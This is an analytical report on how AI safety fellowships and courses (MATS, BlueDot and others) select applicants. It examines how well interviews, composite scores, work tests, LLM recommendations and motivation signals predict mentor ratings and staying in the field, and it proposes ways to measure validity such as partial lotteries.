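For cohort 10.0, a language model also recommended whether each applicant should advance with each stream they applied to. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing in 97.7% of the cases where a stream later ranked the applicant. MATS concludes that the model reliably identifies the people streams want, but it recommended advancing in 91% of all 9,143 cases, so random recommendations at the same rate would have identified about 91% of those people.

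The strength of the model's recommendation was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of applicants with a strong recommendation, 2.1% of those with a weaker one and 0.7% of those the model recommended rejecting. These figures give an AUC of about 0.64. Streams could see the recommendations, so some of the agreement may come from mentors following them. The figures also don't measure how the applicants would perform.

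### Structured and unstructured interviews

Structured interviews predicted performance better in hiring research than interviews did in the student courses. Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interviews and job performance, after correcting for unreliable performance ratings. Without that correction, and assuming a reliability of 0.52, the correlation is about 0.30, which is similar to the correlation for MATS reviewers' scores of written applications.

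Unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, have a worse record. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether such interviews can make forecasts worse. The researchers asked 76 Carnegie Mellon University students to predict other students' grade averages for a particular semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes, and most also made a prediction about another student without an interview. Participants knew each student's previous average, and the researchers told them it was the best single predictor.

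Predictions made without an interview had a correlation of 0.61 with the real grades, compared with 0.31 for predictions made after one. Participants would have done best by repeating the previous average, which had a correlation of 0.65. The researchers think interviews supply a lot of irrelevant detail, which distracts people from the few facts that matter.

Halfway through some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly began answering yes if the first letters of the last two words in a question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you like math?" would get a yes and "Do you study every night?" would get a no, whatever the truth was. The interviewers didn't notice. They rated the usefulness of the information they got at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 when interviewees answered similar questions honestly, though this difference could be due to chance.

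Dana and colleagues also describe a real case of interviewers making sense of whatever happened. A panel was impressed by how composed a candidate was after arriving 25 minutes late, but she had been told a later time and thought she was five minutes early.

The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that they inspire too much confidence. In the second experiment, participants watched interviews instead of conducting them, and this did not make their predictions worse. This may be because previous averages were less predictive in that experiment. Judging from the grades listed in the paper, previous averages correlated with later grades at about 0.62 among the seven cases in the first experiment, but only about 0.37 among the eight in the second. With so few cases, both figures are very uncertain.

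Dana and colleagues recommend not using unstructured interviews. That seems too strong for research fellowships, because no signal on an application form predicts research performance nearly as well as past grades predict future grades. An interview can also reveal a rare but decisive fact, such as that an applicant can't explain a paper she supposedly wrote. Dana and colleagues accept that interviews could be worthwhile if avoiding a few very bad choices matters more than average accuracy. A program could find out whether its interviews help by having reviewers score applicants before and after meeting them, then checking which score better predicts mentors' ratings.

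The closest evidence from research training is discouraging but not conclusive. Hall and colleagues found that interview ratings didn't distinguish biomedical PhD students who published a lot from those who published little. They averaged the ratings for each of 142 students, who had typically met five faculty members for half an hour each.

Selection is unlikely to explain all of this, because the program made offers to 220–250 of the roughly 300 people it interviewed each year. However, a sample of 142 would miss a correlation of 0.2 about a third of the time. Referees' ratings had roughly that correlation, but the researchers could test them in a larger group. This study alone therefore doesn't show that referees are better judges than interviewers. Hall and colleagues add that the interviews may have identified people who were a poor match for the university's labs, and that any the program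 turned down don't appear in the data.

### Panels and the advantage of winning

Researchers can look up what a fellowship panel's winners and rejected applicants did next, but comparing them can make the panel look better at judging talent than it is, because the award itself gives winners money, time and a better résumé. If a panel chose winners by coin flip and the award helped each of them write two more papers, the winners would publish more than the rejected applicants, and the panel would look like a good judge of talent.

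Researchers can partly separate the two effects by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose winners have an average panel score of 8 and later write six papers each, while rejected applicants have an average score of 5 and write three. Suppose also that applicants who barely won write five papers, and those who barely missed out write three and a half. These two groups had nearly the same scores, so the award probably caused the gap of 1.5 papers between them. If the award helps everyone equally, it accounts for half of the overall gap of three papers. The other 1.5 papers go with a three-point difference in panel scores, so each extra point predicts about half a paper more.

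This method is called regression discontinuity, and Thomas-Walters has proposed it for AI safety fellowships. Programs already have the scores, and anyone can look up whether a past applicant works in AI safety or has published. Most cohorts are too small to analyze alone, so programs would have to pool their data. Programs could also use the same records to test how well scores predict success among rejected applicants, whose success can't be due to the program's help.

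Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, objected that comparing the 15th-best applicant with the 16th reveals little about the top three, who may matter more than everyone else combined. They also couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of admitted applicants ending up in the top tenth. That is weaker evidence for the ratings than it sounds, because ten courses of 15 people would have only about 15 people in the bottom tenth, and even if the ratings were worthless, the chance that none of them reached the top tenth would be about one in five.

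A MATS staff member argued against admitting people at random, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and because a worse cohort could be a serious loss if advanced AI is only a few years away. Thomas-Walters replied that looking back at past applicants wouldn't require changing anyone's admission. That seems right, and the comparison would take MATS little effort. Its main weakness is that two applicants with similar scores may have seemed very different to the mentors who interviewed them.

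In the LSE data, admitted applicants were more likely than rejected ones to engage with the group, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for interview and written application scores. The course may not have affected engagement while it was running, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Researchers also test whether language models can imitate review panels. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) uses applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. The applications and reviewers' scores are available because Sweden gives the public access to official records. A model that matched those scores might save a funder time, but it would also copy the panel's mistakes. A program that wants to predict applicants' later research therefore needs to compare both the model's and the panel's scores with what the applicants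 went on to do.

A 1979 Texas law created a cleaner, though accidental, test of a panel's judgment by forcing the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students after it had finished choosing. The school had already rejected all 50, largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues recount that by the end of medical school and a further year of training, these students had done about as well in their courses and clinical work as the school's first choices, and were no more likely to have dropped out.

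Both groups had the same training, so the advantage of getting in can't have distorted the comparison. The school could also see how people with worse interviews performed. Fifty students are too few to rule out a modest difference, and medical school may bring weaker students up to a common standard in a way that a three-month research project doesn't. A fellowship could run a small version of the same test by admitting a few people its interviewers had narrowly rejected, without telling mentors which ones they were.

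## Motivation, prior engagement and staying in the field

Programs prefer fellows to stay in AI safety, but a fellow can do excellent research for three months and then take an unrelated job. Staying probably depends on different factors than research quality does, such as savings, visas, job openings and how much someone cares about the problem. Programs use application forms to try to measure how much applicants care, but no AI safety program appears to have published a test of whether the answers predict who stays, and even the number who stay is uncertain.

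### How many people stay

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Of all respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were researching it independently.

Only 46% of the roughly 157 MATS alumni replied to its survey, and 56 said they were still in the field. The true rate would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left, 63% if half of them had, and 90% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left had less reason to reply than those who had stayed.

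In an advertisement for its winter 2026 cohort, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, but it didn't explain how it got this figure. After its 2024 survey, MATS said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, which is usually public, so the 80% may come from that search. If so, it doesn't depend on people replying to a survey. In its summer 2026 advertisement, MATS gave a figure of about 80% for alumni in general, with no cutoff date, so it may have included people who were still in an extension. The 75% that MATS reported in August 2026 covers everyone who finished before 2026, and may be lower because the most recent alumni in that group had less time to find a job.

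Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended any of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of who counted, and calls it directional. He thinks the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, because many people don't list the fellowship. One reader pointed out that he had found 218 people from MATS, while MATS had counted 446. The reader suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer had a reason to mention MATS, though some may be senior researchers who want fewer messages from strangers. The profiles also include people who were still in a fellowship, who may count as working in AI safety for that reason alone.

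The lowest figure comes from a follow-up of the 2024 extension. About five months after it ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows. Of those 18, eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three were unemployed.

| Source | People covered | What counts as staying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 | Employed, interning or independent in alignment | 78% |
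| MATS, winter 2026 advertisement | Finished before 2025 | "Working on AI safety/security" | 80% |
| Clay | 647 from nine programs | Clay's judgment of each profile | About 80% |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |

Three of these figures are close to 80%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures cover many of the same people (a third of Clay's profiles are from MATS) and most of the likely errors would shift them in the same direction.

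The figures also use different definitions of staying in the field. Independent researchers make up more than a third of those who stayed in the 2024 survey. Some of them had grants and productive projects, but others may have been working on a paper between jobs. Counting the four people with some related work as having stayed would raise the rate for the extension from 61% to 83%. Work at a major AI company is also hard to classify. MATS noted that alumni on safety teams at such companies usually chose the alignment category, but some also said they worked on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

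A better measure would be what each admitted person was doing after a fixed time, such as 18 months. That would distinguish a person who never found a job in the field from one who worked in it for three years and then left.

### Why signals of staying are hard to find

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni again, and 123 people responded. The resulting analysis gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents who worked at AI safety organizations. The range in the text is 50% to 80% or more, but the table, which covers 106 respondents, shows at least 83% for every cohort. The table's rows add up to about 101 of 106, or 95%.

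Tables in the MATS collection are usually more reliable than the text around them, but this one is probably wrong. It also lists about 86 of the 106 people as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These include all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1, even though the survey took place around the time their MATS extension was starting. Perhaps whoever analyzed the survey misread a question, for example by treating where people hoped to work as where they did work. The text and table also differ on the benefits of MATS. According to the text, alumni mostly named connections and a stronger résumé, but in the table more people named research or technical skills (32) than a stronger résumé (30) or professional connections (24).

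If the table is right, only about five of the 106 weren't at an AI safety organization, which makes it nearly impossible to find out what predicts leaving. Suppose half of the 106 had taken an AI safety course before applying, and that courses have no effect on who stays. About 6% of the time, the five leavers would still all have taken a course or all have skipped one, so even that result, the most lopsided possible, wouldn't meet the usual 5% standard for significance.

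Misclassification also matters more when few people leave. If MATS wrongly recorded 5% of the 101 people who stayed as having left, the number of recorded leavers would double from five to ten, and any signal that predicted leaving would look much weaker. A PhD student who studies AI safety at an ordinary university could easily be misclassified this way.

If 80% had stayed in the field, about 21 of the 106 would have left, which is still too few to detect most realistic effects. Suppose 15% of people with some signal leave, compared with 25% of people without it. A study of 106 people, half with the signal, would have about a 25% chance of detecting this difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 500 people. MATS has more than 500 alumni, but the admissions records in the May 2026 analyses go back only to cohort 6.0, and the program's most recent fellows haven't had time to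 leave. Several programs would probably need to combine their data.

Surveys can also hide a real link between commitment and staying. People who left the field but still answer the survey are probably unusually attached to it, so they will look more committed than leavers in general. This is another case of collider bias, because both commitment and staying make people more likely to respond. Looking up everyone's job online would reduce the problem.

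People leave the field for many reasons that have little to do with motivation, and even a perfect measure of commitment at application would not capture them. MATS partly blamed the unemployment among its 2024 extension fellows on a shortage of safety jobs. Almost all the fellows who answered a survey at the end of that extension wanted to join an existing safety organization, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had aimed for a frontier lab and got a safety job there. Other fellows worried about visas or living from grant to grant.

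PhD students also quit mostly for reasons that an admissions committee can't foresee, such as family or money. But GRE subject tests were better than the general tests at predicting who finished a degree. If that is partly because high subject scores reflect interest in the field, as Kuncel and colleagues suggested, it may be better to measure interest by what applicants have learned than by what they say about themselves.

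### Motivation and prior engagement at MATS

The risk-ranking score measures how closely an applicant's ordering of AI risks agrees with a reference ordering. In cohort 10.0, MATS found a correlation of 0.14 between this score and being ranked by a stream. The R² is only 2%, but streams ranked applicants with scores in the top fifth four times as often as those with scores in the bottom fifth. The last column below is a new calculation from MATS's figures.

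| Fifth of applicants, by score | Average score | Streams showed interest | Ranked | Ranked, among those who drew interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

MATS concluded that most of the effect came from earlier stages and that the score predicted little more once applicants reached the streams, but its own figures don't support this. The AUC for being ranked was only slightly lower among empirical applicants at Stage 3 (0.61) than among all applicants (0.65). In the last column, among people in whom a stream had already shown interest, those with the highest scores were twice as likely to be ranked as those with the lowest. Mentors may have noticed in interviews the same quality that the score measures.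 But MATS didn't compare people with equal composite scores, so high scorers may also have been better researchers.

Prior engagement was a weaker predictor. MATS counted how many types of AI safety activity each applicant checked, such as courses and research programs, and this count had an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing. The count is very crude, since someone who has taken four courses checks the same box as someone who has taken one. A mistake in the form also swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programs, so for many applicants MATS can't tell which ones they attended.

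How long applicants had been engaged with AI safety was a little more informative. Its AUC was 0.60, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.65, though MATS dismisses it as close to chance. Only about 1,200 applicants gave a usable answer.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* examines reapplying, another possible sign of commitment. About a quarter of the applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached Stage 3, the rates were 25.9% for returning applicants and 14.6% for first-time applicants.

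The gap in rates between returning applicants and the rest narrows at Stage 3, as MATS says, if measured as a ratio (from 2.4 to 1.8), but it widens in percentage points (from 9 to 11). The two groups had almost the same average composite score at Stage 3, 2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for the rest, and the gap in their rates is far too large to be due to chance. So streams apparently preferred returning applicants for a reason the composite doesn't capture.

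Persistence may explain why returning applicants do better, but there are more ordinary explanations. People who came close the first time are more likely to try again, and they may have spent the months in between doing research that mentors had heard about. Some returning applicants had already been fellows. According to a comment on Clay's post, about 10% of each MATS cohort has attended before. If 10% of the people ranked for cohort 10.0 were former fellows, leaving them out would lower the rate for returning applicants from 15% to about 12%, still twice the rate for first-time applicants.

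All these results are about selection. They don't show that people who score well on the risk question, or who apply twice, are more likely to be working in AI safety two years later. MATS could start to find out by matching names across its application records to identify returning applicants in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, then looking up where those fellows work now. It could also compare fellows' current jobs with the motivation scores that reviewers gave in 8.0 and 9.0, and with mentors' ratings of mission alignment. The comparison with mentors' ratings would also show whether the lower mission-alignment ratings of fellows with high coding scores are related to where they work now.

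### Commitment, agreement or coaching

It isn't clear what the risk-ranking score measures. MATS treats it as evidence of whether people want to work on AI safety for the right reasons, but the question is about what applicants believe. Suppose the reference ordering puts loss of control over AI first and the concentration of political power fifth. An applicant who has worked on the second problem for three years, and plans to spend the rest of her career on it, would lose points for ranking it first. Another applicant might match the whole ordering because he recently read a popular introduction to the subject.

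The score may still be useful if agreement helps people work together, or if people who disagree with a program's priorities tend to move to other work. But selecting for agreement will bring in fewer people who might notice that the program's priorities are wrong, which is a real drawback in a young field whose researchers disagree about which risks matter most.

Coaching is also a problem, because the form has a preferred answer that applicants who know people in the field can probably guess. A language model could produce a plausible ordering in seconds. Reviewers at Lateral, which runs a workshop for people moving into AI safety, similarly felt that some applicants were guessing at the "correct" answers in their written applications. Lateral advises applicants to mention signs of commitment that required some sacrifice instead, such as organizing a Saturday reading group or taking time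 off work to study.

Signals of motivation that take months are harder to fake than those that take minutes, but not everyone can spare that much time. A software engineer with savings can take three months off, while someone who supports her parents can't, even if she cares more. A program could partly adjust for this by asking what applicants did with the free time they had.

MATS could test the three explanations because they imply different results. If the score measures commitment, it should predict who stays in the field. If it measures agreement, it should correlate more strongly with mentors' ratings of mission alignment and safety knowledge than with staying. If applicants are learning the preferred answer, average scores should rise from one cohort to the next and the score's link with being ranked should weaken. The last test is the easiest because it needs only application data,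 though MATS would have to keep asking the same question.

### Selecting people who would have stayed anyway

The best public data linking a signal at admission to later work in AI safety comes from a course rather than a fellowship. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offered places on its 2022 AI alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows up those 342 people. BlueDot used their applications to estimate who was already working in AI safety, then surveyed them in 2024 and searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts. The number working roughly full-time in the field had risen from 18 to 123, or 36% of those admitted.

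This method is sounder than a survey alone because the rate is calculated over everyone admitted. People BlueDot couldn't find are counted as not working in AI safety, so missing data probably makes the rate too low.

According to BlueDot's figures, all 18 people who were already in the field were still there two years later, while 105 of the 324 newcomers (32%) had joined it. This suggests that current work in the field is a strong signal of future work in it. But BlueDot may have calculated the 105 by subtracting 18 from the total of 123 people in the field two years later. If so, a few of the 18 could have left and a few more newcomers could have joined.

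Stated ambition is a more interesting signal because far more applicants have it. Of the 105 who joined the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. Whether this predicted success depends on how many of the 324 newcomers had written the same, which BlueDot doesn't report. If 162 had, then 52% of them joined the field, compared with 12% of the others, and stated ambition was very informative. If 262 had, the rate was 32% in both groups, and stated ambition was useless as a signal. BlueDot could quickly check this in the applications it has.

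BlueDot believes that most of the 20 people without such plans would not be working in AI safety if they hadn't taken the course, whereas it says only that it helped the other 85 find roles sooner and do better work in them. If BlueDot had admitted only people who already wanted a career in the field, it might have had a higher success rate but missed the people for whom it thinks it made the most difference. These are BlueDot's own judgments about the course, and it had no comparison group. Even so, selecting for commitment favors people who would have tried to enter the field anyway.

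Some highly motivated MATS participants might well have entered the field without the program. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without the stipend, which had been $4,800 a month in summer 2023. But motivated people can still have trouble getting a job. One respondent had been applying for years to AI safety positions that fit their constraints. A mentor and a published paper could make a large difference to someone like that, so a high motivation score would be a reason to expect them to gain more from the program, not less.

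The right policy also depends on what a place costs. BlueDot's course cost about £440 per student and £150,000 in total, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 people BlueDot thinks it brought into the field. At that price, it makes sense to admit many people who are only curious. MATS spends $27,000 per fellow on the stipend and computing budget alone, and its mentors have little time to spare, so it has much more reason to want some evidence that a fellow will stay.

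Neither organization can tell from its current data how many committed people would have succeeded without help. A simple first step would be to ask applicants what they will do if rejected, and to hide the answers from reviewers so that applicants have no reason to exaggerate. A year later, the program could check what the rejected applicants did. If most of those who planned to keep trying had entered the field, the program would know that its most committed applicants need it less than their motivation scores suggest.

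## How much all the signals predict together

Programs select applicants using many signals, and several weak ones can together give a decent forecast if each captures something different. The best available test of this is how well everything on a MATS application, taken together, predicts mentors' ratings.

### Mentors' ratings

MATS fitted a regression for each of three cohorts, finding the weights that made application data match mentors' ratings as closely as possible. It used the same features as its publication models: five for cohort 7.0, and nine for 8.0 and 9.0, including the reviewers' four scores. MATS concludes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but its table gives 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0.

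Much of that is noise, because a regression with k random features and n fellows has an average R² of k / (n − 1). The last two columns below are new calculations from MATS's figures.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | R² | R² expected from random features | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

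After adjustment, all three figures are below 25%, so MATS's summary is about right, even though it contradicts MATS's own table. Only the result for 8.0 is clearly better than chance. Random features would do as well as the result for 9.0 about one time in ten.

The reviewers' scores probably account for most of the predictive power. On their own, they had an adjusted R² of 0.12 in both 8.0 and 9.0, and the model for 7.0, which lacked them, predicted nothing. The other five features seem to have added nothing in 9.0. In 8.0, the full model did better than the scores alone, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the full model covered 67 fellows and the test of the scores covered 86.

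Adjusted R² still flatters a program that wants to use these weights on its next applicants. It estimates how well the ideal weights would do, but MATS only has weights fitted to about 60 people, which partly reflect luck. For new fellows from the same kind of group, the expected R² is roughly:

1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) × (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) × (n + 1)/n

This gives 0.10 for the 8.0 weights, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. For 9.0 it gives −0.08, so the fitted weights would do worse than predicting the average rating for everyone. However, all these figures come from fellows who had passed selection, and mentors' ratings are noisy, so the signals probably predict true performance among all applicants somewhat better than this.

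### The composite score

Nobody has published a comparison of the composite with mentors' ratings, so the main evidence on it concerns which applicants the streams wanted. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports AUCs of 0.82 for all empirical applicants and 0.68 for those who reached Stage 3. It also divides applicants into fifths. The last column is a new calculation.

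| Fifth of applicants, by composite | Reached Stage 3 | Ranked | Ranked, among those who reached Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

The composite is clearly related to mentors' preferences, even in the last column, where the Stage 2 cut can't create the pattern. But MATS overstates how strongly. It writes that streams ranked roughly 60–70% of the top tenth of applicants. They ranked only 97 people in the whole top fifth, so even if all 97 were in the top tenth, the rate there would be 57%.

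The exact weights hardly matter. MATS found an AUC of 0.674 with its chosen weights and 0.675 with equal weights for all five grades. Fitting the weights to the streams' choices raised the AUC to 0.710, but MATS measured this on the same applicants it used for the fitting. The fitted weight for machine learning engineering was zero.

In the policy and technical governance tracks, the composites had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75. A single grade for research skills had an AUC of 0.79 in a similar group, so it isn't clear that the other grades helped. A writing test did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 among 82 people. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* describes the ranked applicants' writing scores as visibly higher, but its table gives an average of 3.2 for both groups.

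### The take-home and research-taste tests

The only outside check on the composite is a five-hour engineering test, designed independently of MATS's rubric, for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. Among the 87 applicants who finished the test, the composite's correlation with test results was 0.05 (interval −0.17 to 0.26). Correlations for the individual grades in the composite ranged from −0.17 for mathematics to 0.15 for software engineering. MATS could not distinguish any of these correlations from zero.

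This result is disappointing, but it isn't strong evidence against the composite. Machine learning and software engineering make up only 28% of the composite, so it could fail to measure engineering skill and still predict success in research. The 87 people had also passed several rounds of selection, and even a mild correction for range restriction (u = 1.3) would raise the top of the interval to about 0.33. Doing well on a take-home test also isn't the same as doing well in the program.

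MATS's research-taste test, which asks applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots, looks more promising. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test score predicted who was ranked with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 among the same 393 people. Streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them.

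The test's correlation with the composite was only 0.03, so the two measure different things. Combining two unrelated signals with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.63 should give an AUC of about 0.68, and MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports 0.67. MATS concludes that no signal substantially improves on the composite, and the interval for the test's gain (−0.005 to 0.095) just includes zero. But a gain of 0.045 would be large, because the composite alone beats guessing by only 0.12 in this group. Of the other signals, the risk-ranking score added the most, at 0.03.

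Streams chose whether to use the test, and they seem to have had the results when they ranked people. Some of the test's apparent accuracy may therefore come from mentors trusting the results.

MATS also suggested cutting the test from two parts to one, because scores on the two parts correlate at 0.64. If both parts measure the same ability, one part has a reliability of 0.64 and the full test has a reliability of 2 × 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.78. Dropping a part would shrink the test's correlations with later performance by about 10%, which may be acceptable given the time it would save applicants.

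### Agreement among weak signals

Whether weak signals help one another depends on how much they overlap. If k signals each have a correlation of r with an outcome and c with one another, the correlation between their total and the outcome is:

combined correlation = k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

Five signals that each had a correlation of 0.15 with later success, and were uncorrelated with one another, would together have a correlation of 0.34 with it. If the signals had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the combined correlation would be only 0.19, slightly above that of one signal alone.

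MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five scores put an applicant above the median: the composite, the coding test, the risk ranking, the research-taste test and prior engagement. Streams ranked 9% of applicants with no scores above the median and 67% of those with all five, though only 24 people had all five. Overall, the count predicted ranking about as well as the composite alone, with an AUC of 0.680 compared with 0.678.

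Counting how many of an applicant's scores are above the median is a poor way to combine them. It gives an applicant just above the median as much credit as the best in the pool. It also treats a missing score as a low one, and half of these applicants never took the research-taste test. Adding up the actual scores would better test whether agreement between signals improves prediction.

When the signals disagreed, streams ranked applicants at similar rates whether the composite was high or low. They ranked 16.5% of applicants with a high composite but at most one other high score, and 18.2% of those with a low composite but at least two other high scores. MATS, however, describes the first group as likely to be ranked and the second as having a small chance.

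### Finding the weakest and ordering the strongest

MATS argues that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ordering applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. This is plausible, but MATS's evidence is about which applicants streams chose, not how well fellows performed. The weakest applicants never become fellows, so nobody knows how well they would have done.

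Even as a claim about streams' choices, it only partly holds up. In the policy tracks, streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with low grades for research skills, whereas at the average rate they would have ranked about seven. But MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* describes a "strong composite floor" among empirical applicants at Stage 3 that its table doesn't show. Going up from the lowest tenth, streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in the first four tenths, and 38% in the highest tenth. The jumps are too large to be chance, so the data may mix different kinds of applicants or contain an error.

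MATS recommended rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile of this group. A cutoff at the 30th would have removed 32 of the 130 people that streams ranked, which would be a serious mistake if mentors' judgment is at all reliable.

The composite seems to order the very top candidates poorly. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people. The correlation between the composite and a stream's own order averaged about 0.15 and ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Most lists had seven names or fewer, and with lists that short, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.41 in these correlations, close to the actual 0.42. Streams may therefore not really differ in how closely they follow the composite, although MATS takes the range as a sign that they do.

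In a parallel from machine learning, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up citations for papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference. Reviewers' quality scores correlated 0.22 with citations among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, but only 0.05 among the 414 accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

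*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the low correlation among accepted papers to range restriction, which probably explains much of the gap. If the conference had accepted papers on score alone and the relationship were equally strong at every score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. That is at the top of the interval around the observed 0.05, so reviewers may also have been worse at judging strong papers.

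Reviewers had also marked whether each paper might have a major impact, and that score predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25, perhaps because clear papers are both easier to review and more likely to be cited. The best applicants may likewise be hard to rank on a general quality score but somewhat easier to rank on a more specific one.

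### Mentor, project and chance

One of two equally good fellows might join a mentor with a working codebase and a question that turns out to have an interesting answer, while the other spends five weeks discovering that her dataset is broken. Their ratings would probably differ, and no application form could have predicted the difference.

If mentors' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, then 40% of the variation in them is error, and even a perfect forecast of true performance would have an R² of only 0.6. Application data accounts for perhaps 10% to 20% of the variation, which leaves roughly 40% to 50% for everything else that affects performance.

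MATS attributes the unexplained part mainly to what happens after selection, such as the match between fellow and mentor. It may be right, but a regression can't distinguish those effects from lasting qualities that the form doesn't capture, like persistence. Fellows who attend twice could help separate the two explanations. If different mentors in different cohorts rated the same person similarly, the missing information would mostly be about the person.

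MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives some evidence that mentors in different streams look for different strengths. Applicants with higher soft-skill grades were more likely to be chosen for streams on AI control and oversight, but less likely to be chosen for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. No single score can therefore rank applicants correctly for both. These results only cover whom mentors choose, and nobody has shown that fellows do better in streams that match their strengths.

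Luck with the project may matter even more. In Sinatra and colleagues' model of scientific careers, luck accounted for 82% of the variation in citations between single papers by different people. A three-month fellowship usually leaves time for only one project, so one bad result is weak evidence against a fellow. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* makes a similar point about researchers who stayed in the field after early negative evaluations.

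### What weak prediction is worth

A weak predictor can still be very useful to a program with many applicants per place. Suppose MATS fills 120 places from 2,200 applicants using a score that has a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 120 average 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. The admitted applicants would then average about 0.6 standard deviations (0.3 × 2.03) above the mean of all applicants in later performance.

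| Correlation with performance | Fellows' average performance, in standard deviations above the pool | Fellows from the best tenth of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 46 |

A correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the number of fellows from the best tenth of applicants. But the program would still reject 191 of those 220 people, compared with 100 if it had a perfect score to select on. A rejection from such a program is therefore weak evidence of whether someone could do the work.

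The same score is nearly useless for deciding who gets the last few places. Applicants in places 101 to 120 score an average of only 0.08 standard deviations higher than those in places 121 to 140, so their expected performance is only 0.3 × 0.08, or 0.024, standard deviations higher. A random person from the higher group would outperform one from the lower group 50.7% of the time. Even a random person from the top 20 would outperform one from the last 20 admitted only about 59% of the time.

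Reviewers often spend the most time on borderline cases because those are the hardest to decide. More discussion is a poor use of that time unless it brings in new information, such as the results of a work test.

### Better ways to measure validity

The order of borderline applicants matters so little that a program could choose among them at random to get better evidence. It could admit 100 people as usual, then fill the last 20 places by lottery from the next 40 applicants. By the calculation above, this would lower the expected performance of those 20 fellows by about 0.01 standard deviations. If the estimate of 0.3 is about right, a lottery this narrow would waste very little of mentors' time on weaker fellows, which was the MATS staff member's worry about random admission.

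Some research funders already choose at random among proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among them. The standard design, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), is to accept the best proposals, reject the worst and give those in the middle equal chances of funding. A tiny change in score can then move a proposal from certain funding into the lottery, so the paper proposes making the chance of funding rise gradually with the score.

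The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to estimate how uncertain each proposal's rank is, and may draw lots among proposals too close to the funding line to separate. It tells applicants this in advance. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) reports no reaction from them, and cites a New Zealand survey in which most applicants accepted random selection.

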